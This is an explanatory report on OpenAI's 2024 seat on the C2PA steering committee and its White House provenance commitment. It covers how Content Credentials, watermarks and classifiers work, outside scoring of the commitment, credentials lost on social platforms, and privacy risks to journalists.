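# OpenAI's 2024 entry to the C2PA steering committee and its White House provenance promise

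## What OpenAI promised the White House, and what C2PA is

On 7 May 2024, OpenAI joined the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that writes a technical standard for recording where pictures, video and sound come from (C2PA, 2024). Ten months earlier, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would help people tell when audio or visual content is AI-generated, and that it would work with standards bodies to do so.

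Provenance, the word in the coalition's name, means information about where a piece of content came from and how someone made or edited it.

### The provenance commitment of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven technology companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI, in a process that the White House coordinated. Most of the list concerns other matters, such as testing models before release and guarding them against theft. The fifth item is the provenance commitment. Its wording stands in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, and OpenAI published the same text on its own website, so there is no doubt about what the company took on. It is a single paragraph, and it contains four duties:

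1. Develop "robust mechanisms" for audio and visual content from the company's publicly available systems, using provenance records, watermarks or both.
2. Develop tools or APIs (interfaces through which other software can send a query) that determine whether the company's own system created a particular piece of content.
3. Include in the watermark or provenance data an identifier of the service or model that created the content. It need not include anything that identifies the user.
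4. Work with industry peers and standards-setting bodies, "as appropriate", towards a technical framework that helps people distinguish what users made from what AI made.

Some of the commitments are worded more firmly than others. The companies "agree to develop" marking mechanisms and "will" develop the checking tools, but the mark only "should" include the identifier, and "as appropriate" lets each company decide which standards bodies to work with and how closely. A seat on the C2PA steering committee falls under duty 4, the loosest of the duties. Duties 1 to 3 concern what a company builds into its products, so membership alone cannot fulfill them.

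Some key terms are undefined. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's reading from the following week, noted that the commitment sets no precise standard for watermarking. The commitment also has no test for "robust", so a company could apply the word to a mark that survives compression but disappears in a screenshot. Duty 2 doesn't specify who gets to use the tools. The commitment's heading refers to enabling "users" to understand what they are looking at, which suggests a public tool, but a company that opened its detector only to a few researchers could still cite the sentence on tools and say it had built one.

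### What the commitment does not cover

A scope note at the top of the document limits commitments that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, and DALL-E 2 as the example for images. Everything already on the market in July 2023 was therefore exempt, but DALL-E 3, OpenAI's next image model, is covered on any ordinary reading.

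It is less clear which audio and video models the commitment covers, because the note names none. On a strict reading, it would cover Voice Engine, OpenAI's system for producing custom voices, only if Voice Engine were more powerful overall than GPT-4. That comparison makes little sense for a model that only produces speech, and Voice Engine would be exempt. If voice models are instead compared with other voice models, as the note does for images, the commitment covers any that is better than the best one available in July 2023. The second reading fits the purpose of the promise better, since the provenance commitment explicitly includes audio as well as pictures, but the note does not settle the point. OpenAI did not rely on the strict reading. *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) reported that OpenAI had put an audio watermark into Voice Engine and planned to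 attach provenance metadata to output from Sora, its video generator.

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the later version for companies that signed in September 2023, changed the threshold to the signing company's own most advanced model but kept the provenance commitment the same. The new threshold would have made little difference for OpenAI's text and image models, since GPT-4 and DALL-E 2 were its own.

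Duty 1 also applies only to systems that a company introduces "after the watermarking system is developed". There is no deadline for developing a watermarking system, so a company that never finished one could argue that the duty covered none of its products. The same sentence lets companies choose between provenance data and watermarks, but the drafters did not say whether or when the duty would apply to a company that used only provenance data and so had no watermarking system.

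The commitment excludes two kinds of audiovisual content. The first is content "readily distinguishable from reality", which on its face includes cartoons and much obvious fantasy. The second is content that a company designs to be easily recognisable as the work of its AI, such as the default voices of AI assistants. In practice, OpenAI has marked more than the commitment requires. In early 2024 it began attaching metadata to all images from DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT and its API, including images few people would mistake for photographs. One of its own illustrations of the feature is a pixel-art caterpillar in a Santa hat.

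Text is missing too, although the White House fact sheet of the same day promised mechanisms to ensure that users know "when content is AI generated", without limiting this to sound and pictures. The fact sheet is available in full in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Ee and O'Brien noted the discrepancy in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis on the blog of the research group GovAI, and warned that written disinformation campaigns could remain a concern. They could not tell whether text was omitted for technical or political reasons. In an August 2024 update to its May post, OpenAI explained its own priorities by saying that people widely consider audiovisual content the higher risk at its models' current level of ability. OpenAI later changed its position on text because of the EU AI Act; its *Our approach to EU text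 provenance rules*, from October 2026, presents the company's text watermarking as a response to that law.

The commitments are not legally binding. The companies undertook them "immediately", but the provenance commitment contains no deadline, reporting duty or penalty. WilmerHale observed that the package lacked any enforcement mechanism but still called it the administration's most serious step yet towards a regulatory structure for AI. Ee and O'Brien doubted how forceful such promises could be without legislation. The White House itself described the document as a first step towards binding obligations.

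The companies intended the promise to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause doesn't specify a country, so it is debatable whether a European rule on marking AI output could release an American company from a promise to the American government. It is also debatable how much a regulation must overlap with the promise to meet the "substantially the same" condition.

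### Where C2PA came from

Duty 4 mentions standards-setting bodies but doesn't name one. C2PA was an obvious candidate because it had existed for more than two years by then, and Microsoft, another of the seven signatories, had helped found it.

The coalition grew out of two projects intended for different users. One was the Content Authenticity Initiative, which focused on attribution and was started by Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, with the New York Times Company and Twitter. Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) argued that people can be misled when they do not know who altered a piece of content or what changed, and proposed an industry standard that would let creators and publishers attach that information.

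Project Origin came from the news business. Microsoft (2021) traces it to the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2019, where the director of a major news organisation watched several deepfake videos (AI-made footage of political leaders saying things they had never said) and asked what could be done. Microsoft researchers then sketched a "glass-to-glass" system, which would check whether the pixels on a viewer's screen properly represent the light that reached the camera. Microsoft joined the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the New York Times to develop the idea for news. Microsoft dates the project to 2020, while an earlier version of C2PA's own description gives 2019.

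In Project Origin's prototype, a publisher releasing a video computed a digital fingerprint of the file and signed that fingerprint cryptographically. The signature and fingerprint went into a ledger, and the publisher got a receipt. A viewer's browser or video player later looked up the file in the ledger and showed whether the publisher had certified it.

On 22 February 2021 Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, which makes tools for verifiable photography, formed C2PA to merge the two sets of specifications. According to C2PA (2021), the older projects were to continue adoption, prototyping and education in their own communities, while the new body would write the standard.

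C2PA's legal home is the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit that gives standards projects ready-made contracts and governance rules. The foundation has belonged to the Linux Foundation family since 2019, according to the Linux Foundation's *LF Standards & Community Specifications*. Each project's members run it themselves. Working groups draft the specifications and the steering committee approves the final versions, so a seat on the committee gives a member more influence than public support alone would.

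The founders wanted an open standard that any company could use to trace images, video, audio and documents from the recording device to the viewer. AI-generated media was one reason, but helping photographers and news organisations show that their work was authentic was at least as important. Camera makers use the standard for that today, and AI image generators can also use it to declare what they made.

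Because of this origin, C2PA only partly matches the White House promise, which is about recognising AI output. Its specification provides a way to record the history of any file, provided that the maker of each tool opts in. Fakes generated with software that doesn't attach a record lack one, as do plenty of honest photographs. C2PA's explainer gives the answer "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without its credentials. In the same explainer, C2PA stresses that the credentials carry no judgement on whether the information in them is true. Software can check only that the record is intact and that the signer is on a list of trusted parties.

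### Metadata, watermarks and classifiers

C2PA's standard is one of several ways to identify AI output, and OpenAI has used others alongside it. Each meets different parts of the commitment and fails in different circumstances.

Metadata is information that describes a piece of content, usually stored in the same file. Digital cameras, for example, have long recorded the date and exposure settings as metadata. Ordinary metadata proves little, because anyone with the right software can rewrite it. Content Credentials, the public name for metadata in the C2PA format, add a digital signature. The tool that makes an image writes a statement about it, such as that OpenAI's DALL-E generated it. The tool then uses a secret key to sign the statement and a fingerprint of the image. Other software checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has since changed the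 image or the statement.

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US government's standards agency, compares a valid signature to notarisation, because it establishes that the signer attested to the metadata, but the signer may still be wrong. A more practical weakness is that signed metadata is easy to remove. Social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads, sometimes to protect users' privacy, and a person who wants to deceive can do the same.

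A watermark is part of the content itself. The generator makes small changes to the pixels, sound wave or choice of words, typically too slight for a person to notice, and a detector designed for that pattern can find them. Because there is no separate label to remove, a watermark can survive operations that destroy metadata. But it usually carries much less information than metadata, and the simplest kind encodes only its own presence. Many watermarks also need their own detector, so a person with a picture of unknown origin may have to try several companies' services. Watermarks can be forged as well as removed. NIST reports that researchers have faked a wide variety of AI watermarks on images, which would let someone pass off a real photograph as synthetic.

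A detection classifier is an AI model that examines a finished image or recording and estimates how likely it is that a given system generated it. It doesn't rely on a mark, so it can be run on files that have lost every label. Its answer is a probability, and it can both miss AI output and flag human work. Even a small error rate adds up. If a classifier wrongly flagged one genuine photograph in a thousand, a platform that checked a million genuine photographs a day would wrongly flag a thousand of them. OpenAI made the same point about text watermarks, and said that signed metadata, by contrast, has no false positives.

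Suppose somebody generates a picture of a cat in ChatGPT and sends the original file to a friend. The friend can use software to read the file's Content Credentials and learn which company's tool made the picture. If the friend posts a screenshot, the credentials are lost because the screenshot is a new file. A watermark in the pixels may still be there. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company has added one to its images since May 2026 for this reason. Heavy editing might damage the watermark too. A tool that looks only for marks then can't reach a conclusion, which leaves only a classifier's estimate.

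Signed metadata is the most natural fit for duty 3, because it can name the service and the model. A watermark can satisfy duty 1, and so can metadata under a generous reading of "robust". A classifier leaves nothing in the file, so it can count only towards duty 2, which is to provide tools that check whether content came from the company's own system. A public page that reads credentials and watermarks would also serve duty 2, and it could give a more definite answer than a classifier whenever a mark had survived.

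## What OpenAI joined and announced in May 2024, and how it was scored

OpenAI and C2PA each announced on 7 May 2024 that OpenAI had joined C2PA's steering committee, and neither mentioned the White House commitment. OpenAI presented its membership as part of its general approach to showing people where content comes from. Outside reviewers later counted the membership towards the commitment.

### The two announcements

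C2PA called the news a significant milestone and a strong endorsement of its specification. The steering committee already included Adobe, the BBC, Google, Intel, Microsoft, Sony, Truepic and the advertising group Publicis Groupe. In the press release, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, said that C2PA played an "essential role" in bringing the industry together on shared standards and that OpenAI looked forward to contributing. Andrew Jenks, C2PA's chair, called OpenAI a long-time supporter whose existing use of Content Credentials would make it an important voice in the coalition's work.

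Jenks's remark reflects the order of events. Any company can adopt the standard without joining C2PA. When OpenAI joined the steering committee, it was already attaching credentials to DALL-E 3 images and planning to do the same for Sora's videos. Membership can hardly have caused either decision, unless OpenAI was already preparing to join when it made them.

Google joined the committee in February 2024, and Jenks called its membership an important validation of the coalition's approach in C2PA's announcement. Meta and Amazon joined in September. Within fourteen months of the July 2023 commitments, five of the seven companies that signed them were on the committee: Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft, which was a founder. Anthropic and Inflection AI did not take seats.

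OpenAI explained its reasons in a post on its website. It argued that the world needs common ways of sharing information about how digital content was made, and that a standard makes this information easy to recognise whether the content is raw camera output or a picture from DALL-E 3. This is a good argument for a shared format, which spares viewers from trying one company's detector after another. OpenAI also described its work on technology for recognising the output of its own tools, which corresponds to the commitment's separate duty to build checking tools.

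In the post, OpenAI acknowledged the main weakness of Content Credentials, which is that people can still create deceptive content without this information or remove it. It added that they "cannot easily fake or alter" it. OpenAI predicted that the credentials would become more useful as more companies adopted them and people came to expect them. Their usefulness depends heavily on that adoption, because a missing credential is weak evidence of deception while most honest files also lack one.

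OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not make the system work by itself. It wrote that platforms, creators and others who handle a file on its way to the viewer have to help retain the metadata. Google, which runs YouTube, was already on the committee, Meta joined four months later, and TikTok has a seat today. But OpenAI's own seat gave it no authority over how their upload systems handle files.

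In the same post, OpenAI announced a $2 million "societal resilience fund", which it launched with Microsoft. OpenAI said the fund would drive adoption and understanding of provenance standards by supporting AI education. It named three organisations that would take part: Older Adults Technology Services, which belongs to the American older people's organisation AARP; International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy; and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. OpenAI did not specify how much of the money would go to teaching people about provenance. The provenance commitment does not require spending on public education, so the fund did not fulfil any part of it.

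### What a committee seat gives and requires

C2PA has three levels of membership, according to its introduction for prospective members (C2PA, 2025). Anyone can become a contributor for free. General members apply to join and pay $5,000 a year. Steering members join by invitation and pay $27,000 a year, with a cheaper tier for non-profits. Paying members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, at extra cost. These are 2025 prices, and OpenAI may have paid a different amount in its first year, but the cost would have been negligible for a company of its size.

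C2PA operates under the Joint Development Foundation, and its membership agreement and charters set out what the fee buys. A working group participant submits a draft, the group adopts it as the basis for further work, and the group approves the text once it considers it finished. Participants try to reach consensus. If they fail, a decision needs the support of three-quarters of the steering and general members who regularly take part. A general member's vote therefore counts as much as a steering member's in a working group. Contributors can propose text but have no vote when consensus fails. A company that wanted only to influence the technical details could do much of that for $5,000 a year.

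The more expensive steering seat adds control over the project as a whole. The steering committee approves final specifications and decides whether to create working groups, whether to submit C2PA's work to a formal standards organisation such as ISO, and who may join. Each steering member appoints one representative and has one vote. The committee works by consensus where it can, and otherwise needs the votes of three-quarters of the members who attended at least half of its last four meetings.

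Under those rules, a proposal would need seven votes if all nine members named in May 2024 were eligible to vote. OpenAI could not have passed or blocked a proposal alone, but it could have blocked one with two allies, which would have given it real influence over a standard that many other companies use.

Some of the work is also directly relevant to the weakness that OpenAI acknowledged. The technical working group's charter includes finding ways to recover credentials for a file that no longer contains them, and establishing a trust framework, which software uses to decide whose signatures to accept. A company worried about stripped metadata would have good reason to take part in both, but OpenAI did not say in May 2024 which part of the standard it intended to work on.

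The obligations are fairly light. The most substantial is that members of the technical working group must let others use any patents essential to the group's approved specifications without paying royalties. They can exclude particular patents only by giving written notice before the specification is adopted, and leaving C2PA doesn't cancel existing commitments. These rules protect companies that adopt the standard from later payment demands by its designers. All members must also have the rights to any text they contribute, keep their fees up to date and avoid discussing prices or dividing markets with competitors.

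The charter does not require members to use the standard. Members need not announce or market any product based on the project, and they may develop competing products. OpenAI could have sat on the committee without attaching credentials to its images, so the seat and the products need separate assessment, even though both announcements presented them together.

A seat also doesn't commit a member permanently, since it can withdraw at any time by written notice, and three-quarters of the other steering members can demote or expel it. C2PA announced in May 2021 that Twitter had joined the committee, but its *Membership* page for November 2026 lists the company, now X, only as a contributor. Intel, a founder that was still on the committee when OpenAI joined, is now also a contributor. OpenAI has kept its seat for two and a half years, which suggests that its interest continued after the announcement.

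Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI has a vote on the steering committee, but it is much harder to find out what it has done with the seat. Neither announcement named a working group that OpenAI would join, a proposal it had made or a person who would represent it. Under the charter, discussions inside the project are not formally confidential, but members may not disclose them publicly without the approval of the steering committee or the working group concerned.

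### How outside reviewers scored the commitment

The most detailed assessment of the White House promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. It scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024: the original seven, eight more from September 2023, and Apple. The researchers used wording from the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators for each company, which produced 480 judgements.

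The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies had deliberately published about themselves by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis, partly so that every company would control the material it was judged on. They collected key documents by hand and used an AI search service to find more. Two of them then scored every indicator independently, each giving a source and a quotation. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6%), and all four authors discussed the rest until they reached a decision. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

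A company gets a point if it published enough to satisfy the researchers, and a zero if they found too little evidence. A company could therefore do the work and score zero because it didn't publish enough about it, or get credit for a description nobody has checked.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. In the published version, Anthropic followed with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was about 53%. The text of the longer version puts Anthropic and Microsoft level with OpenAI, but its table matches the published scores for both. OpenAI lost its five points on matters such as detecting insider threats and reporting its models' limitations, and none of them concerned provenance.

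OpenAI scored four out of four on provenance. The longer version of the paper gives a reason and a source for each point, and the source is always OpenAI's post of 7 May 2024. The table compares the reasons with what OpenAI reported in that post.

| Indicator | Reason Wang and colleagues gave | What OpenAI reported in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust provenance or watermarking for audio | OpenAI has implemented tamper-resistant watermarking on its audiovisual content | A watermark in Voice Engine, then in a limited research preview |
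| Robust provenance or watermarking for visual content | The same reason | Signed metadata on DALL-E 3 images and a plan to add it to Sora's videos, with no mention of a watermark on either |
| Tools or APIs that check whether content came from the company's own system | OpenAI built a tool that predicts whether DALL-E 3 made an image | A classifier for DALL-E 3 images, with access by application for a first group of testers |
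| Work with industry peers and standards bodies | OpenAI joined C2PA and is working towards developing the standard | A new seat on the steering committee, and an intention to contribute |

The reason given for the visual point is wrong, because OpenAI had not reported a watermark on its images or videos. OpenAI still earned the point because the researchers' published criteria accept either provenance data or a watermark on visual content from any publicly available model, and DALL-E 3's metadata qualifies. Neither the criteria nor the commitment includes a test for "robust", so metadata counts even though people can remove it.

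The audio point is more doubtful because its criterion also requires a publicly available model, and Voice Engine was not one. The post gives no other example of marked audio, so the evidence cited does not support the score. OpenAI may have deserved credit for building an audio watermark before a wide release, but the researchers' criterion required one already in use.

Awarding the point for checking tools is reasonable because the commitment describes them so loosely. OpenAI's classifier is close to the minimum that would qualify, since only a few approved research labs and journalism non-profits could run it, and only on one model's images.

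Wang and colleagues gave the fourth point for joining C2PA, the clearest case of the membership counting towards the promise. Their criterion is whether a company collaborates with others on a technical framework for authenticating content. Joining the committee that approves such a framework is good evidence of willingness to collaborate, but weaker evidence of work on the standard, since OpenAI had joined that same day and wrote of its contribution in the future tense. An active member would have received the same score as one that attended a few meetings.

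Without that point, OpenAI would have scored three out of four on provenance and 80.0% overall, level with Anthropic. Without the audio point as well, it would have scored 76.7%, level with Google. But a company could earn the fourth point without a committee seat. Stability AI, which makes image generators and which the published paper describes as unaffiliated with C2PA, also received it and lost only the audio point. OpenAI might therefore have qualified through some other form of cooperation.

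A full score on these four indicators also doesn't show that a company met the whole commitment. The researchers gave separate points for marking audio and visual content, but had no indicator for the requirement that the mark identify the service or model that made the content. OpenAI's credentials did name DALL-E, so it would probably have met that requirement for images.

OpenAI was one of 14 companies, out of 16, that received full marks for provenance, which had the highest average score of any commitment, at 92.2%. Wang and colleagues explain that many of the 14 got the points automatically because they did not make audio or visual models. Nvidia, for instance, received all four points on the ground that its flagship models generate neither. The same rule, applied strictly, would have given OpenAI full marks without any evidence, since the researchers chose o1, a language model, as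 its flagship. They looked at DALL-E 3 and Voice Engine instead, which was more informative but inconsistent with how they treated Nvidia.

Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was about 84%. The six on C2PA's steering committee all received full marks, while the two outside the coalition, Apple and Stability AI, fell short. That pattern could mean that membership encourages companies to mark their output, or that companies already inclined to do so are the ones that join. OpenAI's own history fits the second explanation better, because it adopted the standard before joining. The scoring also contributes to the pattern, since membership itself could earn a point.

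OpenAI received no points for the societal resilience fund. Wang and colleagues considered it under a different commitment, on helping citizens understand AI, and decided that the fund's description covered understanding of what AI can do but not its nature, limitations or impact. No company received that point. The researchers were strict here but generous on audio watermarking, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between the companies' totals.

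Melissa Heikkilä reached a broadly similar view of the industry in an earlier review for MIT Technology Review, written in July 2024 for the first anniversary of the promises. According to Wang and colleagues, she asked the seven original signatories how they had addressed each commitment, and all but Inflection AI answered. Outside researchers commented on the answers. She found evidence that companies had taken technical steps, including watermarking, but less evidence of progress on sharing information and reporting publicly. Like the later study, her review relied mainly on the companies' own accounts, so neither measured how often a mark survives or whether viewers see it.

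Because the commitments came with no monitoring, Wang and colleagues recommended that future agreements include accountability measures, such as a public report from each company six months after signing. One purpose would be to establish whether the promise had changed what the company did.

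## How Content Credentials mark OpenAI's output, and where they are lost

When someone generates an image in ChatGPT, OpenAI's software writes a signed record, which C2PA calls a manifest, into the file. A file's Content Credentials consist of one or more manifests. The system works well while the file stays intact, but it often fails once somebody edits the file in a program that ignores manifests or posts it on social media.

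### Writing and signing a manifest

C2PA (2026) sets out the process in version 2.3 of its specification. The software that makes or edits a file does four things:

1. It writes assertions, which are individual statements about the file, such as which tool made it, when, and what the tool did to it.
2. It computes a hash of the file's bytes (the file's digital fingerprint) and stores the result as another assertion, which ties the manifest to one exact file.
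3. It lists the assertions in a document called the claim, with a hash of each one, so that any later change to an assertion is detectable.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner.

The second step is awkward because adding the manifest, which normally goes inside the file, changes the file. C2PA therefore leaves the manifest's bytes out of the hash. The software reserves a block of space for the manifest, hashes the rest of the file and then fills in the block.

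The claim also separates statements the signer vouches for from those the signer only passes on, such as information a user typed in. OpenAI can therefore vouch that its model generated a picture without vouching for anything the user wrote about it.

C2PA also encourages software to get a time stamp from an independent authority, which lets a viewer confirm years later that the signer's certificate was valid on the day of signing. Without a time stamp, a manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires or the issuer revokes it.

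### What a check can establish

After verifying the hash and the signature, a viewer's software checks whether the certificate traces back to an authority on a trust list. A manifest is "valid" if the signature is good and nobody has altered the record since, and "trusted" only if the certificate also passes the trust-list check.

The difference between a valid manifest and a trusted one matters for forgeries. Someone could take a real photograph, write a manifest that names DALL-E as the image's maker, and sign it with a certificate they created themselves. The manifest could count as valid, because nothing has changed since the forger signed it, but it should not count as trusted. OpenAI's assurance that people "cannot easily fake" credentials therefore depends on viewing software that checks the trust list and shows the result clearly.

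A trusted credential on an intact file proves who signed the record and that the file has not changed since, but not that the picture or its caption is true. A missing credential does not prove that a person made the file. According to an OpenAI help page, the company's own output may have no signal because it predates the marking, came from an unsupported product or lost its metadata.

### How an edit appears in the record

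In August 2024 OpenAI used an image of a pixel-art caterpillar to demonstrate how credentials record edits. After an edit in ChatGPT added a Santa hat, the updated credentials named DALL-E as the tool and listed the actions taken, including a conversion to the WebP image format.

C2PA calls the original caterpillar image an "ingredient" of the edited one. The new file should contain both the old manifest, kept as history, and a new manifest with its own signature and a hash of the new pixels. Viewing software checks the file against only the newest manifest, because adding the hat changed the picture and the old hash no longer matches.

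OpenAI wrote that this tracks and displays the image's entire history, but it does so only if every tool that handles the image supports the standard. If the user had added the hat in a program that doesn't support manifests, the file would have lost its credentials or kept a manifest that no longer matched the picture.

### Which OpenAI products have carried credentials

OpenAI said in May 2026 that it began adding Content Credentials to DALL-E 3 images in early 2024 and later extended them to ImageGen, a newer image generator, and to Sora.

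OpenAI was less consistent in adding the credentials it had promised for video. By October 2025, shortly after the release described in its *Sora 2 is here* (2025), it was telling users that all Sora videos had them. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) confirmed that a clip from the Sora app had credentials, which included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". But the version of Sora for software developers added neither credentials nor a visible watermark.

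Two smaller, informal tests found further gaps. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported one user's finding that only videos downloaded without the visible watermark contained credentials. The Post described watermark-free downloads as an option for some videos on the "pro" plan, so if the finding was generally true, many users' downloads had no credentials. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found in early 2026 that Sora's download button kept the credentials, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. The second test shows that a person could lose the credentials without special tools, or even by accident.

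OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on 26 April 2026, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, and ended the developer service on 24 September with no one-to-one replacement, according to its *Video generation with Sora*. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October that the company planned to bring Sora back. For now, OpenAI's help page lists Content Credentials for images only. Audio generated by OpenAI's tools has a SynthID watermark instead.

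### Conformance, and whether OpenAI was slow

In May 2026, two years after joining the steering committee, OpenAI announced that C2PA had recognised it as a conforming generator. However, the conformance programme did not exist for more than half of that time.

C2PA launched its conformance programme on 4 June 2025 at a summit in New York, as IPTC (2025), the news industry's technical standards body, reported. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* calls this a soft launch and reports that the programme later opened fully. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a briefing from the month before, describes an initial focus on self-assertion, meaning that companies would vouch for their own products.

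Similarly, C2PA provided for an official trust list in January 2024, but C2PA (2025) acknowledges that it maintained the list internally and unofficially until the programme took over. When OpenAI joined the steering committee, no company could yet obtain the formal recognition that OpenAI announced in 2026.

The fair measure of OpenAI's delay is therefore a little under a year. Google was faster with its Pixel 10 phone, which reached the programme's highest security level within months. The comparison is only rough, because a phone that signs photographs is a different product from an online image generator.

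Conformance lets other conforming software recognise OpenAI's signature without a separate arrangement with the company. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that conforming generators must use certificates traceable to C2PA's list, and conforming viewers must check that list. OpenAI wrote that provenance only works if it survives beyond the first platform, and that conformance "makes that possible". But OpenAI's conformance doesn't oblige any platform to preserve the credentials OpenAI attaches.

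### How files lose their credentials

OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads and downloads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots as common causes of lost Content Credentials. Unlike a screenshot, which is a new file, a resized picture can keep its manifest, but resizing changes the file's bytes, so the hash no longer matches. C2PA notes that accidental changes break the link between manifest and file just as deliberate ones do.

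Social media platforms often compress images and videos when users upload them. The compressed file no longer matches the old manifest, so keeping that manifest isn't enough to preserve the file's history. The platform would have to sign a new manifest for the compressed copy and include the original as an ingredient. The specification allows this, so platforms can avoid the loss.

C2PA also lets software recover a lost manifest. The signer can keep a copy in an online repository and link it to the content through an invisible watermark or an approximate fingerprint, either of which may survive compression. Software that finds the watermark or computes the fingerprint can then look up the manifest. OpenAI describes the SynthID watermark on its images as a backup signal of origin, not as a way to recover the manifest.

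### What platforms did with the credentials

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters generated a video with Sora, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials, and posted it to eight social platforms using the default settings. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube showed viewers any notice. It read "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI, and appeared in the video's description, where people had to click to see it.

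One clip can't establish how often each platform fails, but a one-off upload problem is unlikely to explain eight failures out of eight. Companies on the steering committee owned several of the platforms: Google owned YouTube, Meta owned Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft owned LinkedIn. TikTok, then a general member of C2PA, also failed. A Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that adoption would take time. Andrew Jenks, C2PA's chair, responded that users must have access to information about how content was made and that the industry had to keep evolving its approach.

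Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether viewers see a label. In its first audit, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks in autumn 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest did best with AI images, labelling 55% of them. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool.

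A platform that shows no label may still have read the credentials. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Internal use may help moderators, but it doesn't help the people the White House promise was meant to help.

The second audit, in March 2026, found that labelling had improved since October on every platform except Instagram. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* covers more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

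Platforms labelled OpenAI's files much more often than the overall figures suggest. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models. Two of these platforms belong to fellow members of the C2PA steering committee. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's credentials but missed Google's, because Google used a more complex version of the C2PA format.

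Meta's Instagram is the clearest failure by a fellow committee member. According to IPTC, it seems to check for an older, unsigned metadata tag that declares a file AI-generated, and not for C2PA manifests. OpenAI puts its declaration inside the manifest, so Instagram apparently misses it. Although Meta had by then been on the steering committee for a year and a half, its own AI images carried the older tag but no Content Credentials, so LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise them.

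IPTC recommends that AI companies write both the older metadata tag and the signed manifest. For OpenAI, this would be an easy way to reach Instagram's users. The older tag is easier to forge because it has no signature, but software that reads manifests could still rely on the manifest's signature.

All these tests were fairly easy for the platforms, because the testers posted marked files and made no reported attempt to hide the files' origin. A person who wants to deceive can remove the credentials first. A label also doesn't mean the credentials are still in the file, since a platform can read a manifest on upload, show a label and then delete the manifest. Anyone who then downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere would pass on an unmarked copy.

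Credentials are still rare on the wider web. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that an automated crawl up to July 2026 found a C2PA manifest in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. The total includes images that never had credentials, so the percentage doesn't measure how often credentials are lost.

### The privacy objection

Credentials that survive can expose people who need to stay anonymous. The human rights group WITNESS made this case in its 2026 report *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which around thirty experts reviewed. According to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), the report sets out seven scenarios in which misused regulation, capture of the system or careless implementation could lead credentials to expose people or restrict what they publish. The report is not an argument against provenance technology.

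*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes at length a scenario about a documentary filmmaker. She enters her name and email address when she installs her editing software. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, but the file still contains her name.

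WITNESS also warns that governments could require journalists to attach their identity before publishing, and that this would need no change to C2PA's specification. Even without names, someone could reconstruct a photographer's movements from the times, places and device details in their published work. The specification's own example of a photograph's manifest includes the GPS position.

C2PA says creators should be in control. The standard is opt-in, and C2PA strongly encourages software makers to let people decide whether to include certain information. Later editors can remove assertions from an earlier manifest if the new manifest declares the removal. Quinn (2025) explains that C2PA removed personal identity from the core specification in January 2024 and that a separate group now maintains the mechanism for adding it.

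These protections are sensible, but they would not have helped the filmmaker. C2PA encourages software makers to offer a choice but does not require it, and her software technically offered one. Moving the identity feature out of the core specification made no difference to her because her software used the separate group's extension. Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, note that individual products can override C2PA's opt-in approach. They also warn that missing metadata can count against content, which pressures people to disclose more than they would like.

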